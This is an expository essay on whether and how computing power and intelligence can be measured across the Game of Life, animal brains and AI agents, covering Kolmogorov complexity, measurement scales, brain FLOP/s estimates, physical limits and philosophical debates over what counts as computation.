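# Measuring computational power and intelligence across simulations, organisms and machines

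## The systems compared and what a measurement must do

People speak of computing power and intelligence as amounts, saying that a new chip has more computing power than an old one or that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a goldfish. Engineers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed many ways to measure one or the other, usually for a single kind of system. Problems arise when someone applies one of these measures to a different kind of system.

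Someone might want to rank a patch of the Game of Life, a flatworm and an AI agent. The Game of Life is a simulated world on a grid of squares, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. A flatworm is a small animal that has a very simple brain and crawls toward food and away from light. An AI agent is a program that works through a task by itself, such as writing a piece of software and then testing it. Most people would rank the AI agent as the most intelligent and the patch of squares as the least. The order for computing power is much less obvious, because a large enough Game of Life can run any program that the AI agent's computer can run.

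Ranking simulations, organisms and machines with one number requires a rule that always gives a bigger number to the system with more of the quantity being measured. Any two numbers are either equal or one is bigger, so the rule must rank every pair of systems or treat them as tied, even when one is better at finding food and the other is better at chess.

Arguments about the future of AI depend on a numerical measure of intelligence. A forecast that machine intelligence will double every so many months makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity that can double. The same is true of the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines that improve machines far surpass humans. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) complains that many people expect AI to overtake humans and transform relations between the two, yet no one can clearly explain how wide the gap is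 now. The dispute is therefore partly about whether such a quantity exists and partly about how fast it grows.

### The Game of Life and universal computation

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update their states by the same local rule at each time step. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, including diagonal ones. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies.

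That is the whole rule, and it includes nothing about objects or movement. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* describes several patterns that behave like objects on the grid. Among them are the glider, a group of five live cells that moves across the grid in a four-step cycle, and the eater, which destroys gliders and keeps its own shape. Conway guessed that a large enough random grid would probably, after a long time, produce intelligent animals that copy themselves.

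Conway and two colleagues proved a more definite result, which is stated in terms of Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table of rules determines what the machine prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol under the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* starts with a machine that has only two states. It prints 0 in one state and 1 in the other, moving right and switching states each time, so it writes 010101 and so on forever.

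Turing also designed one machine that can imitate all the others. Someone writes the rule table of the machine to be imitated on the tape, as text. The universal machine then repeatedly looks up the rule that applies, carries it out and records the result further along the tape. Turing universality is the ability to compute anything that any computer can, given unlimited memory and time.

The Game of Life can perform any computation that a digital computer can. The proof consists of building a computer's memory, wires with a clock, and logic gates out of Life patterns. Paul Rendell later constructed a Turing machine on the grid. Therefore, no general method can predict whether a starting pattern will eventually die out, because such a method could also be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which no program can do in all cases.

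If computing power means the class of functions a system can compute, Life has at least as much as the AI agent's computer. But Life is universal only on an unlimited grid with a well-chosen starting pattern. A sealed patch of 10 by 10 cells can hold only 100 bits at a time, and because it has 2^100 possible configurations, it must eventually repeat itself. Real computers are finite too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that computing some Turing-computable functions could take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Universality is also a yes-or-no property, so it can't rank the systems that have it. Comparing how much computing power they have requires a different measure, based on their rate of operations, their amount of memory, or perhaps the algebraic structure of their update rules.

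### Kolmogorov complexity

Some measures start from a description of a system instead of its behaviour. The standard tool for these is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. It is defined as K(x) = min{length of p : U(p) = x}, where x is the string, p is a program, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs p.

A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a loop that prints 1 ten thousand times. Writing the number 10,000 takes about 14 bits, and the rest of the loop adds a small, fixed number of bits.

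If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times and write down the results, almost certainly no program that prints the string is much shorter than the word "print" followed by the whole string. There are 2^10,000 strings of that length but fewer than 2^9,990 programs shorter than 9,990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. The digits of pi look as patternless as the coin tosses, but a short program prints them. High complexity in this sense means randomness. A patch of Life filled by coin tosses scores higher than a patch of the same size with a lone glider in it.

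Changing the reference machine changes the lengths of programs. For any two universal languages, the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string, though how much this difference matters depends on the string. For example, placing a Java translator written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for a string x gives a LISP program that prints x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the translator, and the same argument works in the other direction.

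Kolmogorov expected the complexity of a string to differ between reasonable machines by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, in a remark that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces. A few hundred bits are negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, his own example, but can exceed the entire length of a short string. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives the 18-digit example 011001011010110101, which may have no description much shorter than itself. Yet someone could design a universal language with a one-symbol command for printing it. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore regard a bare statement of a particular string's complexity as not very meaningful. The theory describes how complexity grows as strings get longer.

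The length of the shortest program that prints x also cannot be computed in general. As *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains, this is again because some programs never stop. To be sure that no shorter program prints x, one would have to run all the shorter programs and might wait forever. Any estimate is therefore an upper bound, which drops whenever someone finds a shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether it will drop again. In practice, people compress the data with a program such as gzip and use the size of the compressed file as the estimate. This works tolerably for many kinds of data, but gzip cannot compress the binary digits of pi.

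### Agents and environments

Intelligence seems to be about what a system does, and a string doesn't do anything. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and even programs without bodies. They borrowed a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In this framework, a system called the agent acts in a world called the environment, which returns observations and sometimes rewards.

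Their example is a coin game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar (or nothing) is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%. An agent that notices this and switches to guessing two will earn, on average, more than four times as much as one that keeps guessing one. The reward takes the place of instructions, so a tester can use treats to test a dog, which can't be told the goal.

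The framework doesn't specify what goes on inside the agent, which is its main advantage for comparing unlike systems. For a flatworm, the observations are light and chemicals in the water, the action is crawling, and the reward can be food. An AI agent fits the framework at least as easily. Legg and Hutter use the framework to define a score called universal intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more.

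The patch of Life fits badly because nothing in the rule marks where an agent stops and its environment begins. An observer could draw a line around a glider and treat whatever runs into the glider as its observations, but the observer would have to invent the reward.

### What a number on a scale can mean

Suppose someone has solved all that and assigned the flatworm a 30 and the AI agent a 60. Is the agent twice as intelligent?

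Temperature is a useful comparison. Water at 60 degrees Celsius is about 10% hotter than water at 30, not twice as hot. The 10% comes from the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero and puts the two temperatures at about 333 and 303. In Fahrenheit they are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces the mistake of saying "twice as hot" to the zero of the Celsius scale, which is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature.

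The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how much their numbers can change without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, only order matters, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit. We can multiply all the values by a positive number and add a constant without losing information. On a ratio scale, ratios are meaningful too, and only the unit can change, as from inches to centimetres. Temperature in kelvins, length, mass and duration are all measured on ratio scales.

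Saying that one agent is twice as intelligent as another requires a ratio scale. An interval scale allows adding 100 to every score, so 30 and 60 could become 130 and 160, and the second score would no longer be double the first. An ordinal scale allows squaring the scores, which would make the second four times the first. A claim that machine intelligence doubles every year also requires a ratio scale for each year's comparison.

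IQ does not meet that demand. Testers fix the average at 100 and choose how many points make up one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. According to Legg and Hutter, 15 is common in the United States and 25 in Europe. A person two standard deviations above average therefore has an IQ of 130 by one convention and 150 by the other. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, placed intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. He thought psychologists did not need to define zero intelligence, which may be true when they are comparing schoolchildren.

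Some physicists went further than Stevens and denied that ordering alone justified assigning numbers. Norman Campbell, the best known of them, argued that fundamental measurement requires a way of physically adding things, such as laying rods end to end, which nobody can do with sensations. The same objection applies to intelligence, but it probably doesn't rule out measuring it. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that if two attributes jointly produce an effect, and the effects are ordered in the right way, one can construct additive scales for both attributes without physically adding objects together. A proper scale of intelligence is therefore not impossible in principle, but someone would have to find the orderly pattern that supports it.

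### Five tests

A measure meant for the patch of Life, the flatworm and the AI agent has to face five tests:

1. Does it apply to all three kinds of system?
2. Can anyone compute it, or at least estimate it?
3. Does it survive a change in how someone describes the system?
4. Does it match the clear cases?
5. What type of scale does it give?

To compare unlike systems, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) propose in *On the universality of cognitive tests* to keep the task exactly the same and fit the interface to each subject, provided the interface neither gives away nor hides information about the task. They mention Kate Allatt, who was thought to be in a vegetative state until people realised she could spell out words by blinking. A score of zero may mean only that the tester chose the wrong interface, which is a constant risk when testing flatworms.

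Legg and Hutter's intelligence score cannot be computed, and they defend it by comparing it to the definition of randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes some fixed list of statistical checks, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that tests only approximate it. That is a fair defence of a definition, but a claim that intelligence doubled last year needs two actual values, or estimates with errors small enough to tell a doubling from no change.

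The test about descriptions is easiest to see in Life. If we group the cells into two-by-two blocks and treat each block as one cell with 16 possible states, the number of cells falls to a quarter even though the world hasn't changed. Memory in bits stays the same, since four two-state cells and one 16-state cell both hold four bits.

An exact measure can still be wrong, and applying it to cases where the answer is already clear can reveal the error. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests, though nobody thinks it was intelligent. Later, researchers gave humans and some simple learning programs the same exercises in a prototype of a universal test, and the humans did not score clearly higher. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly.

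This may seem circular, since it uses our opinions about intelligence to check the measure meant to replace them. The makers of early thermometers were in the same position, because they did not know exactly what temperature was. The measure also need not match our opinions perfectly. Chen uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's example of "fish", a word that covered whales and seals until zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. A good measure of intelligence may also change some of our rankings, but it should not put the flatworm above the human.

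The type of scale determines which claims about growth a measurement can support. An ordinal scale is enough to say that this year's AI agent is more intelligent than last year's. An interval scale also lets us say that the latest improvement was larger than the one before. Claims about doubling times and percentage growth require a ratio scale.

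## Operations per second, and what counts as an operation

The most familiar measure of computing power is the number of operations a machine carries out each second. The usual operation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, such as 6.02 × 10^23. A V100, a graphics chip from the late 2010s, performs about 10^14 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer from 2020, performs about 4 × 10^17. Unlike IQ, FLOP/s is a ratio scale, on which zero means no operations at all, so we can say that Fugaku is 4,000 times as fast as a V100.

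Even among computers, the figure depends on which operation is counted. A FLOP can involve numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits. Engineers also used to rate machines in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and one instruction does more work on some processors than on others. In their 2008 roadmap for simulating a whole human brain, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that the number of FLOP/s a machine delivered per MIPS varied at least a hundredfold.

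A rate also leaves out memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step.

### Counting events in the brain

As far as anyone knows, nothing in a brain adds floating-point numbers, so we can only estimate a brain's computing power in FLOP/s indirectly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and compared several estimation methods.

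The most common way to estimate a brain's operations per second is to count the signals arriving at its synapses. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it makes that neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith's best guess is that the average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second.

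The next step is to decide how many FLOPs to count per event. If only the amount a spike adds to the next neuron's voltage matters, the count is one, since a computer can do the same with a single addition. If the exact time course of the voltage matters, or the way synapses change as the brain learns, the count is higher. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per event, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

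Some of this uncertainty comes from ignorance about brains that better data could resolve. Several earlier estimates assumed that neurons spike 100 times per second, which is almost certainly too many because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged just 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

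The total also depends on whether we count only the moments when a spike arrives, which better data about spikes won't settle. Many simulations update every synapse every millisecond, even when no spike has arrived, which comes to 10^17 or 10^18 updates per second for the same brain. Estimates for neurons similarly depend on the model used. Simple models of a neuron need about 100 FLOP/s each, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, need about a million. One research group trained an artificial network to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and running that network takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed as much, the total would be 10^21 FLOP/s.

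In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power a simulation would need at successive levels of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of things the simulation would have to track by the number of updates per second and the FLOPs per update.

| Level of detail | What the simulation tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
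| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of small parts of each cell | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Chemicals of metabolism | 10^18 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

(The row for spiking neurons doesn't quite multiply out. At the ten FLOPs per update that the roadmap assumes, it should come to 10^19.)

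All the rows are for the same brain, but the top and bottom figures differ by 28 orders of magnitude. Some rows are more believable than others. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, lists the three levels that participants in the roadmap's workshop found most plausible. Their figures are 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25, which still span a factor of ten million.

We can check the method on the V100, a chip whose computing power we know. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Carlsmith points out that someone who had no idea how the chip worked, and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick, would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. They would have counted real events, but at the wrong level. A good measure should give much the same result however someone describes the system, and counting events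 can give very different ones. The method could also underestimate a brain's computation, if something important happens inside neurons at a level nobody has counted.

### Scaling up from a part

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, see how many FLOP/s the computer needs, and scale that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying signals from a small patch of the scene. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement in such a patch took about 100 calculations. At ten detections per second, a million patches require 10^9 calculations per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded this up to 100,000, and got 10^14 calculations per second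 for the whole brain.

More recent artificial networks can predict the individual spikes that retinal cells produce in response to natural scenes. Estimates based on two of these networks suggest that covering the whole retina would take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, if those networks are representative. These figures are at least 10,000 times Moravec's, largely because they are for reproducing the cells' output, while his was for detecting edges and movement.

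The multiplier used to scale from the retina to the whole brain is just as uncertain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the retina model and the multiplier, estimates for the whole brain range from 10^12 to 10^20 operations per second.

The visual cortex, which does most of the later processing in vision, is even harder to estimate. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person needs roughly 10^10 FLOP/s to handle ten pictures a second. But the visual cortex does far more than sort photographs, and nobody knows what share of it the program replaces. Carlsmith tries several shares, gets results between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and admits that the inputs are largely made up. The question of what share the program replaces may have no definite answer, in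 which case more data about the brain wouldn't help.

Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. This is a reasonable summary of poor evidence. The estimate is of how much computation would be sufficient, and a more efficient program might do everything a brain does with far fewer operations, so even a perfect estimate of this kind would not measure how many operations the brain itself performs.

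### The biosphere's DNA

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) estimates how many operations per second all living things could perform. It puts the DNA in the world's organisms at about 5 × 10^37 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. When a cell uses a gene, an enzyme moves along the DNA and builds an RNA copy at about 30 letters per second. The paper counts each letter copied as one "nucleotide operation" and estimates that if all the DNA on Earth were in use at once, the biosphere would perform about 10^39 of these per second. That is about 10^22 times the rate of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

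This comparison sets nucleotide operations against FLOPs, which have very little in common. The enzyme reads one of four nucleotides and attaches the matching one, so a four-row table describes everything it can do. A FLOP takes two numbers and produces a third that depends on both, and a program can use the result in the next operation. A computer can therefore work out the orbit of a comet with enough FLOPs, while nucleotide operations of this kind only give a cell an RNA copy of its DNA, however many it performs.

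The estimate mostly reflects how much DNA a cell contains. An onion cell has about five times as much DNA as a human cell, so it would get about five times the computing power. The estimate doesn't count proteins switching genes on and off in response to conditions inside and outside the cell, which is more like computing than what it does count.

The multiplication also assumes a separate enzyme on every letter of DNA, since thirty letters per second is the speed of one enzyme. The bacterium *E. coli* has 4.6 million base pairs and only a few thousand of these enzymes. The figure of 10^39 is therefore a very generous upper limit, and there is another reason, from physics, to doubt that any real biosphere could reach it.

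### Physical ceilings

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69.

A brain runs at about 310 kelvins, so erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

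To convert this to FLOP/s, suppose the brain did 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least eight bits, and the ceiling is about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Digital multiplication circuits also erase many intermediate results. An efficient design erases about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the ceiling to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but a computation doesn't have to erase any. If a machine adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, it loses information, because 7 could also have come from 2 and 5. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 4. In theory, a machine can perform any computation in this reversible way, using modestly more time and memory, and Landauer's principle then sets no minimum energy per operation.

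Brains probably don't do this. A single spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, which doesn't seem typical of a system that saves as much energy as possible. Several physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith consulted thought that matching a brain would take far fewer FLOPs than the number of bits the brain could erase. The principle alone doesn't prove this, and their argument depends on what brains seem to be like.

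The same kind of calculation rules out the largest biosphere figure. Adding one letter to an RNA copy uses at least about as much energy as a cell gets by splitting one molecule of ATP, its main fuel, which is about 25 kT, or 10^-19 joules. At 10^39 letters per second, the world's cells would need 10^20 watts, nearly 600 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Other ceilings come from quantum mechanics. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits per second. In 2000, Seth Lloyd based a similar limit on a theorem that a physical system with energy E can change from one state to a completely distinguishable one at most 4E/h times per second, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). His limit assumes that the computer's whole mass is converted into energy, and he remarked that its memory would look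 like a thermonuclear explosion. For one kilogram, E = mc² gives 9 × 10^16 joules, and so about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

All estimates of the brain's computing power are far below that ceiling. Even the estimate for simulating its individual molecules, 10^43 FLOP/s, is about 50 million times lower. The ceiling applies to changes of state, whether or not they amount to a computation, so it is the same for a kilogram of laptop as for a kilogram of rock, even though only the laptop can run a spreadsheet.

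### Whether a rock computes

It seems obvious that the rock isn't computing anything, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object goes through the steps of every computation of a certain kind. Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, quotes Putnam's theorem, which covers machines with a finite number of states and no input or output. The argument goes roughly like this:

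1. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because heat, light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Any collection of physical states can count as one state of a computation.
3. An object carries out a computation if its physical states, labelled in this way, go through the computation's states in the right order.

Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through physical states we can call r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just as the machine would. With a longer list of labels, the rock's states would match the steps of a much more complicated machine.

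Putnam's theorem also allows any number of steps in any stretch of time. If we divide one second into a thousand pieces, or into 10^20, the rock performs that many operations per second, so its speed would depend entirely on how we label its states.

John Searle similarly argued that, under some description, the wall behind his desk is running his word processor, because the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the program's steps. He thought this showed that objects compute only relative to an observer who interprets them, and that computation isn't a physical feature of anything.

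In a 1996 reply, David Chalmers rejected the third premise. A pocket calculator that shows 12 when someone presses 5 + 7 is adding because it would have shown 13 if they had pressed 5 + 8. The labels on the rock describe only the sequence that happened, not what the rock would have done from a different starting state. Chalmers argued that an object carries out a computation only if it would have behaved correctly from any of the computation's states, including those it never enters.

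He then found a gap in his own reply. If an object contains a reliable clock and a part that can sit in any of many positions and stay there, a suitable choice of labels can make it match any machine without inputs, including what that machine would have done from other states. So he added a requirement about structure. Most interesting computations have states made of parts, and each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, with the parts influencing each other in the right way. A computer running a 10 by 10 patch of the Game of Life keeps a hundred cells in a hundred places in memory, and flipping one cell can change the next state of only that cell and its neighbours. There is no reason to expect a hundred regions of a rock to affect each other in that pattern.

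Chalmers's test is a good answer to Putnam. It defines computation by which states lead to which, a structure that mathematicians can also study with transformation semigroups. But it doesn't give an object a single speed. The V100 passes the test both as a set of 2 × 10^10 switches and as a machine that multiplies numbers. Both descriptions are correct about everything the chip would have done under other conditions, but they give rates that differ by a factor of 200,000.

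### Functions and behaviour

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini offers a way to choose among descriptions. On his mechanistic account, an object computes only if its function is to process strings of symbols by a rule that depends on the pattern of the symbols, not on what they are made of. A chip's multiplier has that function because engineers built it to multiply, and evolution can give functions to body parts in much the same way. A rock doesn't compute because it has no function. A stomach doesn't compute either, because its function is to break down food, a process that depends on the food's chemistry.

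Zenil calls it dogmatic to rule out digestion as computation in advance, and argues that if we can explain a stomach mechanistically, the stomach has the sorts of properties that make something a computer. This seems to miss Piccinini's point, since he requires a computer to have a particular kind of function as well as a mechanism.

A more serious difficulty is that we need to know what a part is for before we can count its operations. Outside the sensory and motor systems, neuroscientists mostly don't know what task a given brain circuit performs. Even unlimited data might not be enough to find out. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple processor used in some early home computers. They could record and alter anything they liked, but the methods still didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. Piccinini's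 account may be correct about brains, but nobody can use it yet to say what one operation of a brain is.

Zenil's own proposal is to call an object a computer to the degree that people can change its behavior by changing its inputs, a property Zenil calls programmability. This can be tested without examining the object's internal workings. Zenil modeled the approach on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a judge asks questions without seeing who or what is answering. Here the questions are inputs and the judge is a program that compresses files.

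To apply the test, a researcher runs the system from n different inputs, records everything it does for t time steps, and compresses each record. The compressed length is a rough estimate of the record's Kolmogorov complexity. The researcher then adds up the differences in length between one input and the next, and divides by t(n − 1) so that longer runs and longer lists of inputs don't automatically score higher. For example, if three inputs give compressed records of 400, 900 and 500 bytes after 100 steps, the differences are 500 and 400, so the result is 900 divided by 200, or 4.5. The researcher repeats this for longer and longer runs, fits a curve to the results, and takes the slope of the curve as the score.

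In Zenil's ranking, a rock scores zero because it does the same thing whatever anyone tries. A lamp has two inputs, on and off, and scores close to zero. Calculators rank higher, and general-purpose computers and human brains are at the top. Zenil argued for this ranking but didn't measure any of these objects for it. A flatworm should score above zero, because it crawls differently in the light and in the dark.

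This gives a sensible reply to Putnam. Someone could grind up the rock and build a computer from the pieces, but as long as it remains a rock, nobody can make it do anything else. Zenil accepts that whether something computes depends on the scale at which we look and on the observer, who chooses the inputs and the compression program. On this account, it makes no sense to ask whether the whole universe computes, because nothing outside it could supply an input.

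The test cannot distinguish between quite different behaviours that compress to the same length. A system could also hide its abilities from any compression program by producing output that looks random. Zenil defines programmability as variability together with outside control, but the formula measures only variability, so a system could score well even if it responds to inputs in ways nobody can use. The scale's upper limit is also unclear, because the paper says in one place that a universal computer's score approaches 1 and in another that it goes to infinity.

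The test also can't replace FLOP/s, because it doesn't count operations. The kind of operation used in the biosphere estimate would be the least likely to qualify as computation under the test. Zenil doubts that a device that can only return its input is computing at all, and an enzyme that copies DNA letter by letter does very little more than that.

### Converting one rate into another

It is hard to put brains and chips on one scale by setting an exchange rate between synaptic events and FLOPs, because the rate depends on which way we convert. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Most people need several minutes to multiply two seven-digit numbers with a pencil, so a person performs less than a hundredth of a FLOP per second. A computer that can do everything the same person's brain does probably needs something like 10^15 FLOPs per second. Both conversions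 are reasonable, but they differ by a factor of more than 10^17. Units of the same quantity, such as inches and centimetres, convert at the same rate in both directions.

"Operations per second" therefore refers to several different quantities. For machines that perform the same operation at the same precision, it is a rate on a ratio scale, so one machine can be said to be twice as fast as another. The figures for the brain are the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to perform a certain list of tasks or run a simulation at a certain level of detail. The biosphere figure is the speed of a chemical reaction multiplied by an amount of DNA, and Lloyd's figure is a limit on how fast matter can change.

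An estimate of the brain's computing power can be useful if it is given with the level of biological detail it assumes. If a model of groups of neurons captures everything that matters, a machine that performs 10^18 FLOP/s has the computing power of a thousand human brains. If the electrical state of every small part of every cell matters, the same machine has a ten-thousandth of the computing power of one brain. Neither figure measures the machine's intelligence, which also depends on its software.

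## Measuring the computing power of cellular automata

Measuring computing power should be easier in a cellular automaton than in a brain. An automaton is defined by an explicit rule, so we know exactly what its cells are and how each one responds to its neighbours. This mostly avoids the problem of matching physical states to computational ones.

The simplest cases are the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives an output of 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^8 rules. Researchers number them from 0 to 255. Under rule 110, for example, a 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and a 1 stays a 1 unless both its neighbours are 1s.

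Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, a cellular automaton that looks trivial, is Turing universal. Given unlimited space and the right starting row, it can compute anything that the Game of Life or a data centre can, so all three have equal computing power if universality is the measure.

Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv (2026), in *Measuring the Computational Power of Finite Patches of Cellular Automata*, call universality a low bar. Adding a conditional operation ("if this, then do that") is roughly enough to turn a calculator into a universal computer, and hobbyists have designed many programming languages that are universal but almost impossible to use. No real computer is strictly universal, because its memory is finite, so universality does not distinguish a pocket calculator from a supercomputer.

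Universality is also hard to detect, because no general procedure can decide whether an automaton is universal. In *Wolfram's Classification and Computation in Cellular Automata Classes III and IV*, Martínez, Seck-Tuoh-Mora and Zenil (2012) could point to only a few proofs for automata that people had discovered rather than built to be universal, notably rule 110 and Life.

### Wolfram's four classes

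Stephen Wolfram found a finer way to sort automata in 1983, which he describes in *Four Classes of Behavior*, a section of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. He started many automata from random rows of cells, looked at thousands of pictures of what happened next, and found that almost all of them fell into four classes:

- Class 1: almost every starting row leads to the same uniform state. Rule 32 is an example.
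- Class 2: the row settles into simple structures that stay the same or repeat every few steps, as in rule 10.
- Class 3: the pattern keeps changing and looks random in many respects, as in rule 126.
- Class 4: small structures move around and interact in complicated ways. Rule 110 and the Game of Life both do this.

Wolfram originally assigned automata to classes by eye. He later found that many detailed properties of an automaton correlated with its class, much as a material's properties correlate with whether it is a solid, a liquid or a gas. This correlation is a good reason to take the classes seriously as descriptions of behaviour.

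Wolfram's classes work less well as a measure of computing power. Karel Culik and Sheng Yu proved that no general method can determine an automaton's class. Some rules also seem to change class depending on the starting row, as Martínez and colleagues illustrate with rules 22 and 109. The order of the classes also depends on the criterion. Wolfram numbered them by increasing complexity, but he puts class 4 between classes 2 and 3 when ranking them by how much activity they sustain.

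We also don't know how the classes relate to universality. Wolfram suspects that every class 4 automaton is universal. Martínez and colleagues argue that class 3 automata can compute too and may well be universal in principle, though perhaps no one could control and program them.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram went on to propose that there is a highest level of computational sophistication and that almost every process that isn't obviously simple reaches it, which would leave hardly anything to rank. He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It starts from the idea that any process that follows definite rules is a computation, whether it happens in a chip, a brain or a turbulent river.

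As a scale of computing power, the principle has very few levels. Rule 32 is near the bottom because its behaviour is obviously simple, while a storm, a flatworm and an AI agent are all at the top. Wolfram accepts that humans are therefore computationally no more capable than cellular automata with very simple rules. He says the same of intelligence, and doubts that anyone can define it in general without referring to specific details of human beings. In his view, a fluid that carves a lasting channel in a solid surface already has a kind of learning and memory.

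The best evidence for the principle is that researchers keep finding universality in unlikely places. If a rule as short as rule 110 is universal, it seems reasonable to expect that many systems that look at least as complicated are too. But Wolfram grants that even widespread universality wouldn't establish the full principle. He also expects almost any version that mathematicians could readily investigate by proof to be largely irrelevant to the true one, which makes the principle very hard to refute.

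Even if Wolfram's claim is true, it ignores how long a computation takes. His own *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026) shows how much that matters. He ran all 4,096 Turing machines that have two internal states and two symbols, and found that 299 of them compute the same function, returning the input number unchanged. The fastest does this in one step, whatever the number. The slowest counts through many configurations first and can take 2^(n+2) − 3 steps for a number with n binary digits, which is about four million steps for 20 digits.

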